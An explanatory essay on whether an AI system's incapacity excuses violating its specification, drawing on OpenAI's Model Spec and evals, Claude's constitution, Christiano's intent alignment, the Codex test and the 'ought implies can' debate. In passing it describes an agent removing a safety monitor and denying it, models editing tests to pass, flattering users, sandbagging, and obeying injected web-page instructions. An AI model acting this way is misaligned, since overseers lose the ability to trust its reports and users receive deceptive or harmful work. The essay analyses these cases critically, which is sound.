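# Should an AI system's limited capabilities excuse behavior that violates its specification?

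## What a plea of incapacity claims for an AI system

A specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. Both companies train their models to follow these documents and concede that the models sometimes depart from them. When a model breaks a rule, its makers or defenders may offer the capability excuse, which is the claim that the violation should not count, or should count less, because the model was unable to comply.

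People make the same plea for one another, with mixed success. Few would blame a bystander who cannot swim for staying out of the water when someone is drowning, but most would reject bad eyesight as an excuse from a driver who left his glasses at home.

### Specifications and violations

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company calls it a "public description of how we want our models to behave". As the word "want" implies, a specification sets a target. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI usually aims the text zero to three months ahead of what its models actually do, so some gap on the day of publication is by design. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five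 core values*. In one announcement, Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave and warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Publishing the constitution at least lets outsiders tell which behavior Anthropic intended.

OpenAI gives several reasons why a model may not follow its specification. Training may lag behind a new version of the specification, or may accidentally teach the model the wrong thing. No training covers every situation that comes up with real users. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. Only some of these failures are due to inability, since a model that has learned the wrong lesson may still have all the skill needed to follow the rule.

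A violation is behavior contrary to a rule that applies in the case at hand. Many rules are only defaults and do not apply in every case. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which the company has since replaced, OpenAI (2025) explained that a user who asks for realistic pirate talk switches off the guideline against swearing, so swearing in that conversation is not a violation. Other rules are fixed, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, which no user can switch off. OpenAI uses sample answers to show what counts as a violation. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, a structured plan is compliant, but a reply that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically is a violation. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment, although Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules make violations easier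 to identify.

OpenAI also counts violations, using a test that Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec, and each conversation has its own rubric defining compliance. In one, a business has set up a bot that may reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Only a single haiku complies. A second model grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. In March 2026, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test does not weight its prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

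The grading procedure matters more for the capability excuse than the totals do. The grader receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, but doesn't assess whether the model could have done better. A bot that prints three haiku because it failed to detect the restriction gets the same mark as one that detected the restriction and overrode it.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capability, in roughly these words, as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A model may be able to multiply two long numbers step by step and still tend to guess the product. Its wrong answers are then evidence of that tendency and reveal little about its ability to multiply.

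Researchers measure capabilities and tendencies differently. The usual model of capability gives each task a difficulty and each system an ability. The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty, so more ability never lowers it. A tendency, however, can be too strong or too weak. An assistant that tries to answer every question will eventually invent something, and one that never answers is useless. A newer method therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound, and a system does best when its tendency falls between them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies this method to four tendencies, including ultracrepidarianism, the habit of offering opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in performance.

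A model's general capability is a poor guide to whether it violated its specification because it was unable to comply. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous tools and came under pressure to use them, and found that their general capability was largely unrelated to how safely they behaved. A model that excels at hard problems may therefore still break an easy rule.

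Askell and colleagues trace most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful behavior to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. Harmful values are a matter of propensity, limited knowledge is closer to incapacity, and a lack of wisdom could be either.

The plea is weak for some violations. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Leaving a monitor in place takes no special skill. The plea is harder to assess when a system misreads a number.

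### A wrong dose at the pharmacy

Suppose a company (the developer) builds an AI assistant for pharmacies, and a pharmacy chain (the deployer) installs it at its counters. Usage varies, and the Model Spec uses "developer" for OpenAI's business customers, while Anthropic calls its own business customers "operators". The developer often sets terms for the deployer. For instance, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies its requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance.

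The assistant's specification forbids it from stating a dose that contradicts the medicine's label. A technician scans a label that reads 2.5 mg. The blurred scan hides the decimal point, and the assistant states a dose of 25 mg. The facts behind this error could differ in four ways.

- The assistant could not read the scan. The decimal point was too faint for it, and nothing in its processing marked the reading as doubtful.
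- The assistant could have read the scan, had it checked. It had a tool for enlarging images, and a single use of the tool would have shown the decimal point.
- The assistant could not read the scan, but it could have said so. It had rated its own reading as unreliable, and it gave the number without a warning.
- The assistant could not read the scan, and its developer had sold it as able to. The sales brochure promised accurate readings of worn and blurred labels, and on the strength of that promise the chain stopped having a pharmacist look at them.

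The technician sees the same thing each time, "25 mg" on a screen. A grader that compared the reply with the rule would fail the assistant in all four cases. (The Model Spec Evals, as Guo and Wolfe released them, would not include such a case at all, because they cover text and leave out images.)

### Duty, breach, blame and loss

Asking whose fault the wrong dose was combines four questions: whether the assistant had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether anyone is to blame, and who bears the loss.

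A defender of the assistant that had no hint of the decimal point may argue that no rule can oblige a system to see what it cannot see, so the assistant had no duty on this occasion and broke none. A critic can answer that the rule only forbids stating a wrong dose. Stating no dose would have satisfied it, and the assistant could do that without being able to see the decimal point. The critic's answer is stronger when the assistant knew its reading was unreliable than when it had no sign of trouble.

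If the duty did hold, the assistant breached it, whatever the reason, because the label reads 2.5 and the assistant stated 25. If the developer had worded the rule to require only that the assistant take care to match the label, the assistant that left its enlarging tool unused would still be in breach, but the one that missed the decimal point without any warning sign might not be.

A breach does not settle whether anyone deserves blame for it. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish three kinds of plea. A justification is a plea that the act was permissible in the circumstances. An excuse is a plea that the act was wrong but that the agent deserves less blame for it, or none. An exemption is a plea that the agent is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility. Many people would plead exemption for any software, and would instead hold responsible the company that built the assistant,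 the chain that installed it or the technician who accepted a blurred scan.

Someone who pleads incapacity for the system claims that the assistant could not have read this label, while someone who pleads it for the developer claims that the company could not have built, tested or described the assistant better. If the brochure promised that the assistant would read blurred labels well, proof that it could not read one counts against the company.

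Who pays for the loss is a separate question from who is to blame. A patient who takes ten times the right dose may need hospital treatment, and the patient, the chain, the developer or an insurer has to pay for it. Someone must pay even if everyone involved is blameless, and a contract or a court may assign the cost to a party that did nothing wrong.

### What turns on the answer

What the developer and the deployer should do next depends on which explanation is true. If the assistant cannot see a faint decimal point, a sterner instruction will not help, but the developer can retrain it on blurred scans or have the software reject any image below a set sharpness. If the assistant had an enlarging tool and did not use it, retraining should build the habit of checking, because sharper vision would not change that habit. If it gave an unreliable reading without a warning, it needs to learn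 abstention, which means declining to answer when it cannot answer reliably, and saying so.

Withdrawing the assistant is a more drastic step, which makes sense if blurred labels come in every day and neither training nor a filter deals with them. Compensation addresses the patient's loss but doesn't fix the assistant. The case for making the developer pay it is clearest where the chain dropped its own check because of the brochure. Doing nothing can also be defensible. If a pharmacist reads every label and catches the rare error before the medicine leaves the shop, retraining may cost more than it saves and may break something that now works.

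The developer can also change the rule. When training teaches a model something that contradicts the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and corrects either the behavior or the document. The pharmacy developer could rewrite its specification to forbid any dose based only on a scan. The assistant might then comply without getting any better at reading labels, and the technician would have to type in the label by hand.

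How the developer classifies the error also affects who hears about it. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior. The framework covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, roughly the cases in which a model's aims or habits depart from what its makers intended. A wrong dose that the developer attributes to poor vision might never appear in such a report.

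Even the categories of failure are in dispute. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec separated misaligned goals from execution errors, in which the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out, and gave incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the October 2026 edition puts both under one heading, failures originating with GPT, and would have kept the distinction. In the pharmacy example, that heading would cover both the assistant that could not see the decimal point and the assistant that never enlarged the image. A developer that mistook the second for the first and retrained it for sharper vision would get the same wrong dose again.

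## How definitions of alignment and model specifications treat incapacity

Researchers were arguing about how to distinguish bad aims from bad execution years before OpenAI published a Model Spec. The argument began with the word "alignment", which most broadly means that an AI system does what people want. Some researchers prefer a narrower definition that includes a version of the capability excuse, because a system that tries to do what people want but fails can still count as aligned.

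### Trying to help and managing to help

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, a property he later called intent alignment. He compared such a system to a human assistant who is trying their best to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. Knowing more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

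Under Christiano's definition, therefore, a failure caused by incapacity does not in itself make a system misaligned, but it can still violate the system's specification. The pharmacy assistant that missed a faint decimal point, with no sign that anything was wrong, could be perfectly aligned in this sense and still have broken its rule and given out ten times the right dose.

Christiano also thought it may be meaningless to ask whether a system is aligned if it is too weak to recognize its operator or communicate with them.

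Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, read the definition as dividing the work of building good AI into two problems. The first, motivation, is getting a system to try to do what people want, and the second, competence, is making it good enough to succeed. Both men thought motivation was more urgent. Their claim was about research priorities, and it doesn't imply that developers may leave failures of competence unfixed.

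Critics also doubted that competence problems should take lower priority. Some seemed just as pressing to them, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. A well-meaning system could accidentally do damage in these areas, for instance by producing a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

They also doubted that anyone could draw the line. Suppose a system infers what a person wants from their behavior, but its built-in assumptions about human behavior are so poor that it gets the answer entirely wrong and works hard toward something the person never wanted. One observer may call this an honest mistake and another may call it the pursuit of an unrelated goal, and there may be nothing in the program that settles which of them is right. This is a problem for the capability excuse, which would then depend on how somebody chose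 to describe the system.

Defenders of the definition partly answered this objection by pointing out that if a system can predict that its user would object to an irreversible action and takes it anyway, it is hard to argue that the system was trying to do what the user wanted. In such cases, evidence about the system's capabilities also helps show what it was trying to do.

### The Codex test

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), an OpenAI-led paper, introduced Codex, a language model further trained on public code from GitHub. An appendix to the paper gives a test for misalignment that depends on what a model is capable of and doesn't require establishing what it intends. A model is misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, even though it was capable of giving the preferred output and of telling when the user wants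 that output and when not. Capability here includes abilities that a better prompt or a little extra training would bring out. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

The team applied the test to Codex using HumanEval, their own set of 164 short programming problems with automatic checks of whether a program works. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution containing a subtle bug. They then gave Codex problems to solve, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all subtly buggy. Codex wrote faulty programs more often after the buggy examples. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The gap between results with correct and buggy examples widened as the models got larger.

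Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned because it could write better code, as it did after correct examples, and because they assumed that light training would teach it to recognize a request for correct code. A plausible cause of the misalignment is that Codex had learned to continue a text the way such texts usually continue, and bad code tends to come with more bad code.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" considers the capability excuse that buggy examples may have confused Codex so much that it could no longer write good code. The paper judges this unlikely to explain much, since Codex was trained on code from GitHub, where poor code is common. That reply is reasonable, but the other step in the argument is weaker because the paper assumes, without showing, that the model could learn to recognize a request for good code.

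The main Codex results also show how loose the word "capable" is. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. On a problem about decoding a scrambled string, a single attempt had a 0.005 chance of passing. Current models are far better at programming, but the word is still ambiguous, because a model that succeeds once in two hundred tries is able to do the task in one sense and unable in another.

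The Codex test is stricter than Christiano's definition on careless systems. The pharmacy assistant that had a tool for enlarging images and never used it would count as misaligned under the Codex test, because it could have given the right dose and could tell that the technician wanted the dose on the label. Christiano's definition does not settle this case, since a careless assistant may still be trying to help.

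### Failures that only look like incompetence

A broader definition counts a system as aligned if it actually does what people want, and makes no allowance for inability. This has some appeal for a patient or a regulator, who cares whether the dose is right and cannot inspect motives. But it puts a weak system and a treacherous one in the same class, and the developer still has to find out which one it has before it can fix the problem.

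Other critics accept that true inability matters but dispute how common it is, since models often guess, flatter and cheat in ways that resemble incompetence.

- Guessing: a model that invents a reference may have no way to find the real one, but it could have said that it did not know. If its training gave a blank answer no more credit than a wrong one, guessing was the better policy.
- Flattery: a model may correct a wrong sum when a stranger's name is on it and praise the same sum when the user claims it as their own. It can plainly do the arithmetic.
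- Altered tests: a coding agent that cannot repair a program may edit the program's tests until they pass. The repair was beyond it, but leaving the tests alone and reporting the failure was not.

The argument is most convincing for flattery, because changing a few words of the prompt produces the right answer, which shows that the model was able to give it. It is less convincing for guessing, because a model can report that it lacks an answer only if it can detect this, and it may be poor at estimating its own reliability. Even so, these cases limit how far incapacity excuses a violation, because a system that could not do the task could often still have done something else acceptable.

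### The duty to strive

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant that it "must strive to follow all applicable instructions". The rule stood at the root level, the highest rank, so neither users nor business customers could switch it off. The word "strive" makes this a duty of effort, which an agent meets by trying with proper care, rather than a duty of result, which an agent meets only by bringing about the outcome.

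The same edition used firmer wording elsewhere. An assistant that books a trip or changes software "must adhere strictly" to an agreed scope, which covers what it may do, spend and access. OpenAI allowed no exceptions, even where going further seems to be in the user's interest. An assistant that cannot book the trip within a $4,000 budget has to tell the user and ask for more money. The firmer wording makes sense because an assistant may lack the skill to follow an instruction, but it can nearly always stay within a limit by stopping.

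OpenAI also dealt with inability directly. The assistant could disregard an instruction for only two reasons. One was that the instruction did not apply, for example because it conflicted with a higher-ranking one. The other was that the instruction was "beyond the assistant's capabilities". In that event the assistant had to be explicit about what it could not do and then attempt the remaining instructions, and it could refuse outright only if there was no way to proceed. If a user wants a report with a chart, and the assistant cannot draw charts, it should write the report and say that the chart is missing. Leaving out the chart without comment would be a violation. (There is a caveat for cases where an explanation would reveal confidential instructions.)

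OpenAI counted the Model Spec's own rules among the instructions, so, read literally, the clause would let an assistant cite inability as an excuse for violating the Spec as well as for failing to follow a user's instructions. In practice, this excuse would rarely apply to the root-level rules, because OpenAI describes them as mostly prohibitions, and an assistant can usually obey a prohibition by doing nothing.

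However, the clause does not cover inability that the assistant fails to notice. OpenAI described one way this can happen, though not in connection with the clause. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts part of it, and the user may not know which part the model can still see. Suppose the user said early on never to mention a colleague's illness, and the software has since cut that message. The model can neither follow the instruction nor report that it can't, so the user gets no warning. The pharmacy assistant that had no sign of the missing decimal point was in a similar position, but the one that had rated its own reading as unreliable broke the duty to speak up.

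OpenAI has since put more weight on disclosure. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the October 2026 edition includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another of the edition's five values, care, includes "doing work people can rely on", which comes closer than "strive" did to requiring a result. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which the model should make its errors and risks visible. Mowshowitz nonetheless finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

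A duty of effort also fits OpenAI's practice of writing the Spec up to three months ahead of its models. A developer that knows its models will fall short of a specification when it is published can sensibly require them to try to meet it, because requiring them all to succeed would put them in violation immediately.

### Misunderstandings and slips

In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI classed misunderstanding an instruction under misaligned goals, whereas Christiano considers it a typical mistake of an aligned assistant. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant deletes all of a user's files after being asked to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI also classed an assistant that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page under misaligned goals. It counted a mistake as an execution error only if the assistant had understood the task.

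In the February edition, OpenAI (2025) listed only misunderstanding and deception by third parties as causes of "misaligned goals", so the list did not include bad motives. In the April edition, OpenAI (2025) added misalignment itself as a cause.

| Failure | Christiano's definition | Codex test | Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant misses a faint decimal point and has no sign of trouble | Aligned, if it was trying to help | Not shown to be misaligned, unless it had a latent ability to read the label | Execution error |
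| Assistant deletes all the files when asked to clean up a desktop | Aligned, if it was trying to help | Misaligned, if it could tell what the user wanted | Misaligned goals |
| Assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a web page | Aligned, if it took the instruction to be the user's wish | Misaligned, if it could tell that the user did not want this | Misaligned goals |

OpenAI's remedies help explain its grouping. To guard against misaligned goals, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent, and ask when in doubt. Asking about the desktop would save the files whether the assistant was confused or had a bad goal. To guard against execution errors, the assistant should limit side effects, express uncertainty and give users what they need to decide for themselves. Asking what the technician wanted would not have helped at the pharmacy, because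 the assistant already knew.

The October 2026 edition, which merged those two categories, lists manipulation by third parties separately, according to Mowshowitz. An assistant that falls for a hidden instruction, previously classed under misaligned goals, now belongs to this separate category. The new list sorts failures by where they started, which is useful for security, but it leaves out whether the model could have avoided them, so falling for a crude trick is classed with falling for an ingenious attack.

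### Mistakes and withheld effort in Claude's constitution

In their constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues treat incapacity as a matter of character. They expect Claude to make mistakes, some of them serious, and want it to take responsibility for them and learn from them as a mature adult would, without becoming anxious or perfectionist. They add that if Claude doesn't match the document in some respect, it isn't necessarily misaligned in a deep or dangerous way. This is close to Christiano's view, except that Claude is still supposed to treat the mistake as its own.

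Claude's guidelines are much stricter about effort. They include secretly holding back effort on a task, which safety researchers call sandbagging, among the behaviors Claude should avoid for the sake of safety. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it must do so openly. If it hands over a deliberately weakened result and implies that this is its best work, it is being dishonest.

OpenAI's clause forbids an assistant from hiding that it cannot do something, while the constitution forbids it from pretending that it cannot do better. Both rules depend on someone being able to check what the model could have done, since a deliberately weak answer may look identical to an honest poor one.

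### How OpenAI scores compliance

The Model Spec Evals keep very little of the Spec's allowance for incapacity. One of the points Guo and Wolfe test is the duty to "strive", which in the Spec is a duty to make an effort. But the grader passes or fails the reply regardless of whether the model could have done better, so the test requires a result instead.

The grader may indirectly make a small allowance for inability, since it has the Model Spec and could give credit to a model that openly admits what it cannot do. The credit would be for the admission, so a model that failed without knowing it would gain nothing.

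The test doesn't adjust for a model's age. Guo and Wolfe point out that the Spec has changed since the older models were trained, so newer models should score somewhat higher for that reason alone. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI told each model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the version of the Spec it was trained on, and to ignore later versions. Some of GPT-4o's failures may therefore involve rules it had never learned.

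In the March 2026 results, the newer models GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%, just below the best score, GPT-5 Thinking's 89%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so its lead should be treated with caution. Strict inability probably explains only some of the remaining failures, because the prompts are simple, everyday requests without tricks. But skill does seem to matter in places. GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by at least 10 points in almost every part of the Spec, and by nearly 30 in the part on doing the best work. Guo and Wolfe credit the gains to work on problem solving and factuality as well as on safety and instruction following, and the scores do not separate the effects of these two kinds of work.

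## Whether inability cancels the duty: "ought implies can"

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec let an assistant disregard an instruction beyond its capabilities. Philosophers have long debated a general version of this allowance, the principle that "ought implies can". If the principle is true, a person who cannot do something has no duty to do it and needs no excuse for failing. If it is false, the duty can remain even when the person cannot fulfill it, and inability can at most reduce the blame.

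### The principle

Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, state the principle as a claim about every agent and every act: whatever an agent ought to do, that agent is able to do. This is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, that if an agent is unable to do something, it is false that the agent ought to do it. People who plead inability rely on this second form.

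Philosophers usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, although they disagree about how firmly he held it. Buckwalter and Turri (*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, 2015) quote his remark that "Duty commands nothing but what we can do" and trace support for the idea to Cicero.

Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, defends a version of the principle in which an agent who ought to do something at a given moment can do it at that moment. Specifying the moment matters because people can lose an ability between making a promise and having to keep it.

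Cohen also limits the principle to objective duties, which depend on the facts whether or not the agent knows them. If an elevator button will set off a deadly explosion, Robert objectively ought not to press it, even if he doesn't know of the danger. A subjective duty depends on the agent's evidence. Someone who has good evidence that they can do something, but in fact can't, may have a subjective duty to do it, so the principle would fail for subjective duties.

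### What "implies" could mean

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa point out in *Does ought imply can?* (2017) that the slogan leaves open how "ought" is connected to "can". Philosophers have proposed several answers.

- Entailment: "ought" includes "can" in its meaning, as "bachelor" includes "male". Inability then rules out the duty in every case, and a single genuine exception would refute the principle.
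- Presupposition: talk of what someone ought to do takes their ability for granted, as "Adams has stopped smoking" takes it for granted that he used to smoke. "Adams has not stopped smoking" takes the same thing for granted. If Adams cannot come to a meeting, the question of whether he ought to come does not arise.
- Conversational implicature: a listener infers ability from the fact that the speaker bothered to say "ought". "Some of the guests have left" suggests in the same way that others remain, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them have" without contradiction. Inability would then usually make "ought" an odd thing to say, but not a false one.
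- Fair blame: a person deserves blame for failing to do something only if they could have done it. This is a weaker principle about blame, and it leaves the duty in place.

The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed the presupposition reading in the 1960s, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed the implicature reading in 1984. Only the entailment reading guarantees that someone who is unable to do something has no duty to do it.

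### Arguments for the principle

A common argument appeals to the purpose of duties. Kurthy and colleagues observe that people treat obligations as constraints on behavior, and think it would be rather incoherent for a constraint to stay in force when it cannot have any effect. For example, telling a paralyzed man to rescue a swimmer cannot make him do it.

One reply is that a duty can guide other acts besides the one it requires. Someone who expects to be held to a promise has a reason to set out early and to phone if the train stops. People also use "ought" to judge conduct afterwards. Turri (2017), in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"*, tested the theory that the word has two functions, describing responsibilities and encouraging people to fulfill them, and that only the second requires ability. If the theory is right, urging the paralyzed man to act makes no sense, but he may still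 have the responsibility.

A related argument is that impossible demands are pointless. Those who favor the implicature reading can agree, because a pointless remark, such as telling people what they already know, may still be true.

Other philosophers argue for "ought implies can" from two premises about blame, which Henne and colleagues reconstruct. The first is that nobody deserves blame for failing to do what they cannot do, and the second is that people ought to do only what they would deserve blame for not doing. Henne and colleagues reject the first premise because people do blame someone who made himself unable on purpose. The second premise is at least as doubtful, because it implies that nobody could do wrong and have a full excuse for it.

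Defenders can also point to how readily people withdraw an "ought". Suppose Brit has promised to meet Dan for a beer but has a car accident on the way. Most people would stop saying she ought to meet him. Henne and colleagues reply that people may be responding to her innocence as well as her inability, since they assume she did not crash in order to avoid meeting him.

The argument from deliberation, which Hare and Bart Streumer have both used in some form, is less vulnerable to such replies. Deliberating means weighing reasons for and against possible actions. Nobody can sensibly deliberate about whether to do something they cannot do, so there seem to be no reasons to do it and hence no duty. The argument works well for a person deciding what to do next, but less well for someone judging another's conduct afterwards, who is not choosing among the options. Henne and colleagues concede that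 "ought" might still imply "can" in first-person judgments about the present or future, but they regard this restricted principle as different and much weaker.

### Adams, Brown and the cinema

In Sinnott-Armstrong's best-known counterexample to "ought implies can", Adams promises to meet Brown at six but goes to the cinema instead. When it is time to leave for the meeting, he can no longer get there. If inability cancels the duty, Adams has released himself from his promise by going to the cinema. Michael Stocker and Peter Graham have also rejected the principle, and Henne and colleagues note that such skeptics often rely on their own judgments about these cases.

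Defenders of "ought implies can" reply that Adams had the duty until he made it impossible to fulfill, and that he is to blame for choosing to see the film. Cohen distinguishes what an agent ought to do before becoming unable to act from what the agent ought to do afterward. Adams ought to have set off for the meeting, and he deserves blame for not doing so and for leaving Brown waiting. Both can be true even if he has no duty at six to be somewhere he cannot be.

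The reply preserves almost everything people want to say about Adams, but it does not easily explain what he owes Brown afterwards. A defender can say that Adams must apologize because he did wrong earlier. But if his car had broken down and he had done nothing wrong, many people would still expect him to call Brown and make some amends. A critic can explain this easily, because on the critic's view Adams has broken a promise, though blamelessly. The defender has to find another source for the duty, perhaps an unspoken part of the promise that Adams would either come or let Brown know.

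Both sides condemn Adams for going to the cinema and disagree only about whether he still had an unfulfilled duty at six. Both descriptions fit the facts of the case, which is one reason some philosophers turned to surveys.

### What people say when asked

Henne and colleagues argue that surveys can test whether "ought" entails "can". Competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will deny that Pat is a bachelor. If "ought" entailed "can", speakers who know that someone cannot do something should just as consistently deny that the person ought to do it.

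Buckwalter and Turri ran eight experiments with participants recruited online in the United States. In the first, 80 people read about Walter, who has promised to pick Brown up at the airport but cannot do it because of either a car accident or clinical depression. They then chose one of four statements about whether Walter was obligated to pick Brown up and whether he was able to. Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose the statement that Walter had the obligation but was unable to fulfill it. Of those who read about depression, 88% chose it, although only 32% of that group agreed that Walter was literally unable to go.

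Buckwalter and Turri found similar majorities for other inabilities. When no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl, 95% still said a bystander ought to save her but was not able to. When the bystander was suddenly paralyzed, 78% said he had a moral obligation he could not fulfill, while 74% said he had no legal obligation and was unable to act. This contrast is weak evidence about inability, because 61% said he had no legal obligation even when he could swim.

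Kurthy and colleagues suspected that participants were summarizing the plot. Walter first has an obligation and then has an accident, so "obligated, but not able" describes the story accurately even if the accident ended the obligation. To test this, they gave 123 people the Walter story with differently worded answers. With the original statements, 88% chose "obligated, but not able", which replicated the original result. When the choice was between "obligated, even if" unable and "not obligated, because" unable, only 5% said he was obligated. When the original statements were reordered to put the inability first, participants split almost evenly. In a second study, 23 of 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" said Walter no longer had the obligation after the accident.

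They then retested four of the stories with a new procedure. Participants first confirmed that the person in the story was unable to act, then said whether they personally thought the obligation remained.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: has the duty but is unable | Kurthy and colleagues: still has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Walter cannot fetch Brown after a car accident | 80% | 1 person in 127 |
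| A paralyzed safety worker cannot clear broken glass from a playground | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% |
| A lifeguard cannot reach both of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A suddenly paralyzed bystander cannot save a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

The "because" and "even if" clauses in the new wording might have steered people's answers. Kurthy and colleagues tested this in the playground story by removing the clauses for half of the participants. It made little difference, as 84% denied the obligation without the clauses and 88% with them.

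Their account of the plot does not explain responses to another of Buckwalter and Turri's cases, in which the bystander had lifelong paralysis. He had never been able to save the girl, so he could not have lost a duty when he lost the ability. Yet 95% of participants said that he ought to save her but was unable to, and 85% gave the same answer when the question was about a "duty". Kurthy and colleagues retested only the sudden paralysis case. Participants may have treated the original question as a reading test in both cases, but testing the lifelong case with the newer procedure would give better evidence.

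Many people who said the duty remained changed its content when they explained their answers. They wrote that the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers. This is a duty of effort, which the lifeguard can fulfill, and it is close to OpenAI's requirement that the assistant "strive" to follow instructions. Of the 11 people who said that the bystander still had to save the girl, about half did not seem to believe he was paralyzed, mostly because they thought he was only afraid and could overcome his fear.

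### When the inability is someone's own fault

*Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) returns to Adams and varies the cause of his inability. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version, he leaves on time but his car breaks down at 11:45. In the other, he decides he does not want lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, whether Adams at 11:45 still ought to meet Brown at noon.

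When the car broke down, 68% denied that Adams still ought to arrive on time. When he had stayed at home, 60% agreed that he ought to, though he was just as unable to do so. This is a serious problem for the entailment reading, on which the cause of the inability should make no difference. Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the study, accepted that many people would find such a duty unfair, but told The Duke Chronicle, "I think that's the way morality is" (*Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle*, 2016).

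Cohen answers with a follow-up by Michael Hannon, who repeated the version in which Adams stays at home. This time 70% of participants agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown. Hannon then asked those who agreed what they had meant, and 58% of them chose the explanation that Adams ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier. At most three in ten of all participants therefore held that he had a duty to do what had become impossible. That is far fewer than the original majority, but still a lot of people to be mistaken about the meaning of a word as common as "ought".

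Chituc and colleagues also asked 195 people about a case in which Adams's car breaks down on the way to catch a train with his boss. Among those who accepted that he could not get there, ratings of what he ought to do correlated weakly with ratings of blame (0.24) and barely at all with ratings of ability (0.07). They concluded that blame influences "ought" judgments and ability does not. The test provides limited evidence about ability, because people who all agree that Adams is unable will give similar ability ratings, leaving little variation to correlate with their "ought" ratings. Kurthy and colleagues reanalyzed another of the experiments and found correlations with both blame (0.40) and ability (0.32).

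The surveys cannot settle whether the principle is true, since most people could be wrong about morality and the argument from deliberation does not depend on their opinions. But they make it hard to argue that the principle is true simply because of what "ought" ordinarily means. Henne and colleagues add that philosophers who use the word in a special sense need to explain that sense and show why it is better than the ordinary one.

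There is much more agreement about blame. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant no blame, participants gave the injured Walter an average of 1.95 in Buckwalter and Turri's first experiment and 1.47 in the study by Kurthy and colleagues. In another of Buckwalter and Turri's experiments, 97% said he was unable to go and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that philosophers may have mistaken "blame implies can" for "ought implies can", or that the wish to excuse someone leads people to deny that any rule was broken. The depressed Walter received 4.49, so people may withhold the excuse when they doubt that an inability is real.

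Storrs-Fox (2025) questions whether cases of inability give much support to the weaker principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided.

### Possible, able, or in a position to

Philosophers also disagree about what "can" means in "ought implies can". *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) compares ten versions of the principle in STIT logic, a logic of agency whose name stands for "seeing to it that". At any moment several outcomes are possible, and each of an agent's choices narrows them to a smaller group. Other agents' choices help determine which outcome in that group comes about. An agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every outcome in the chosen group.

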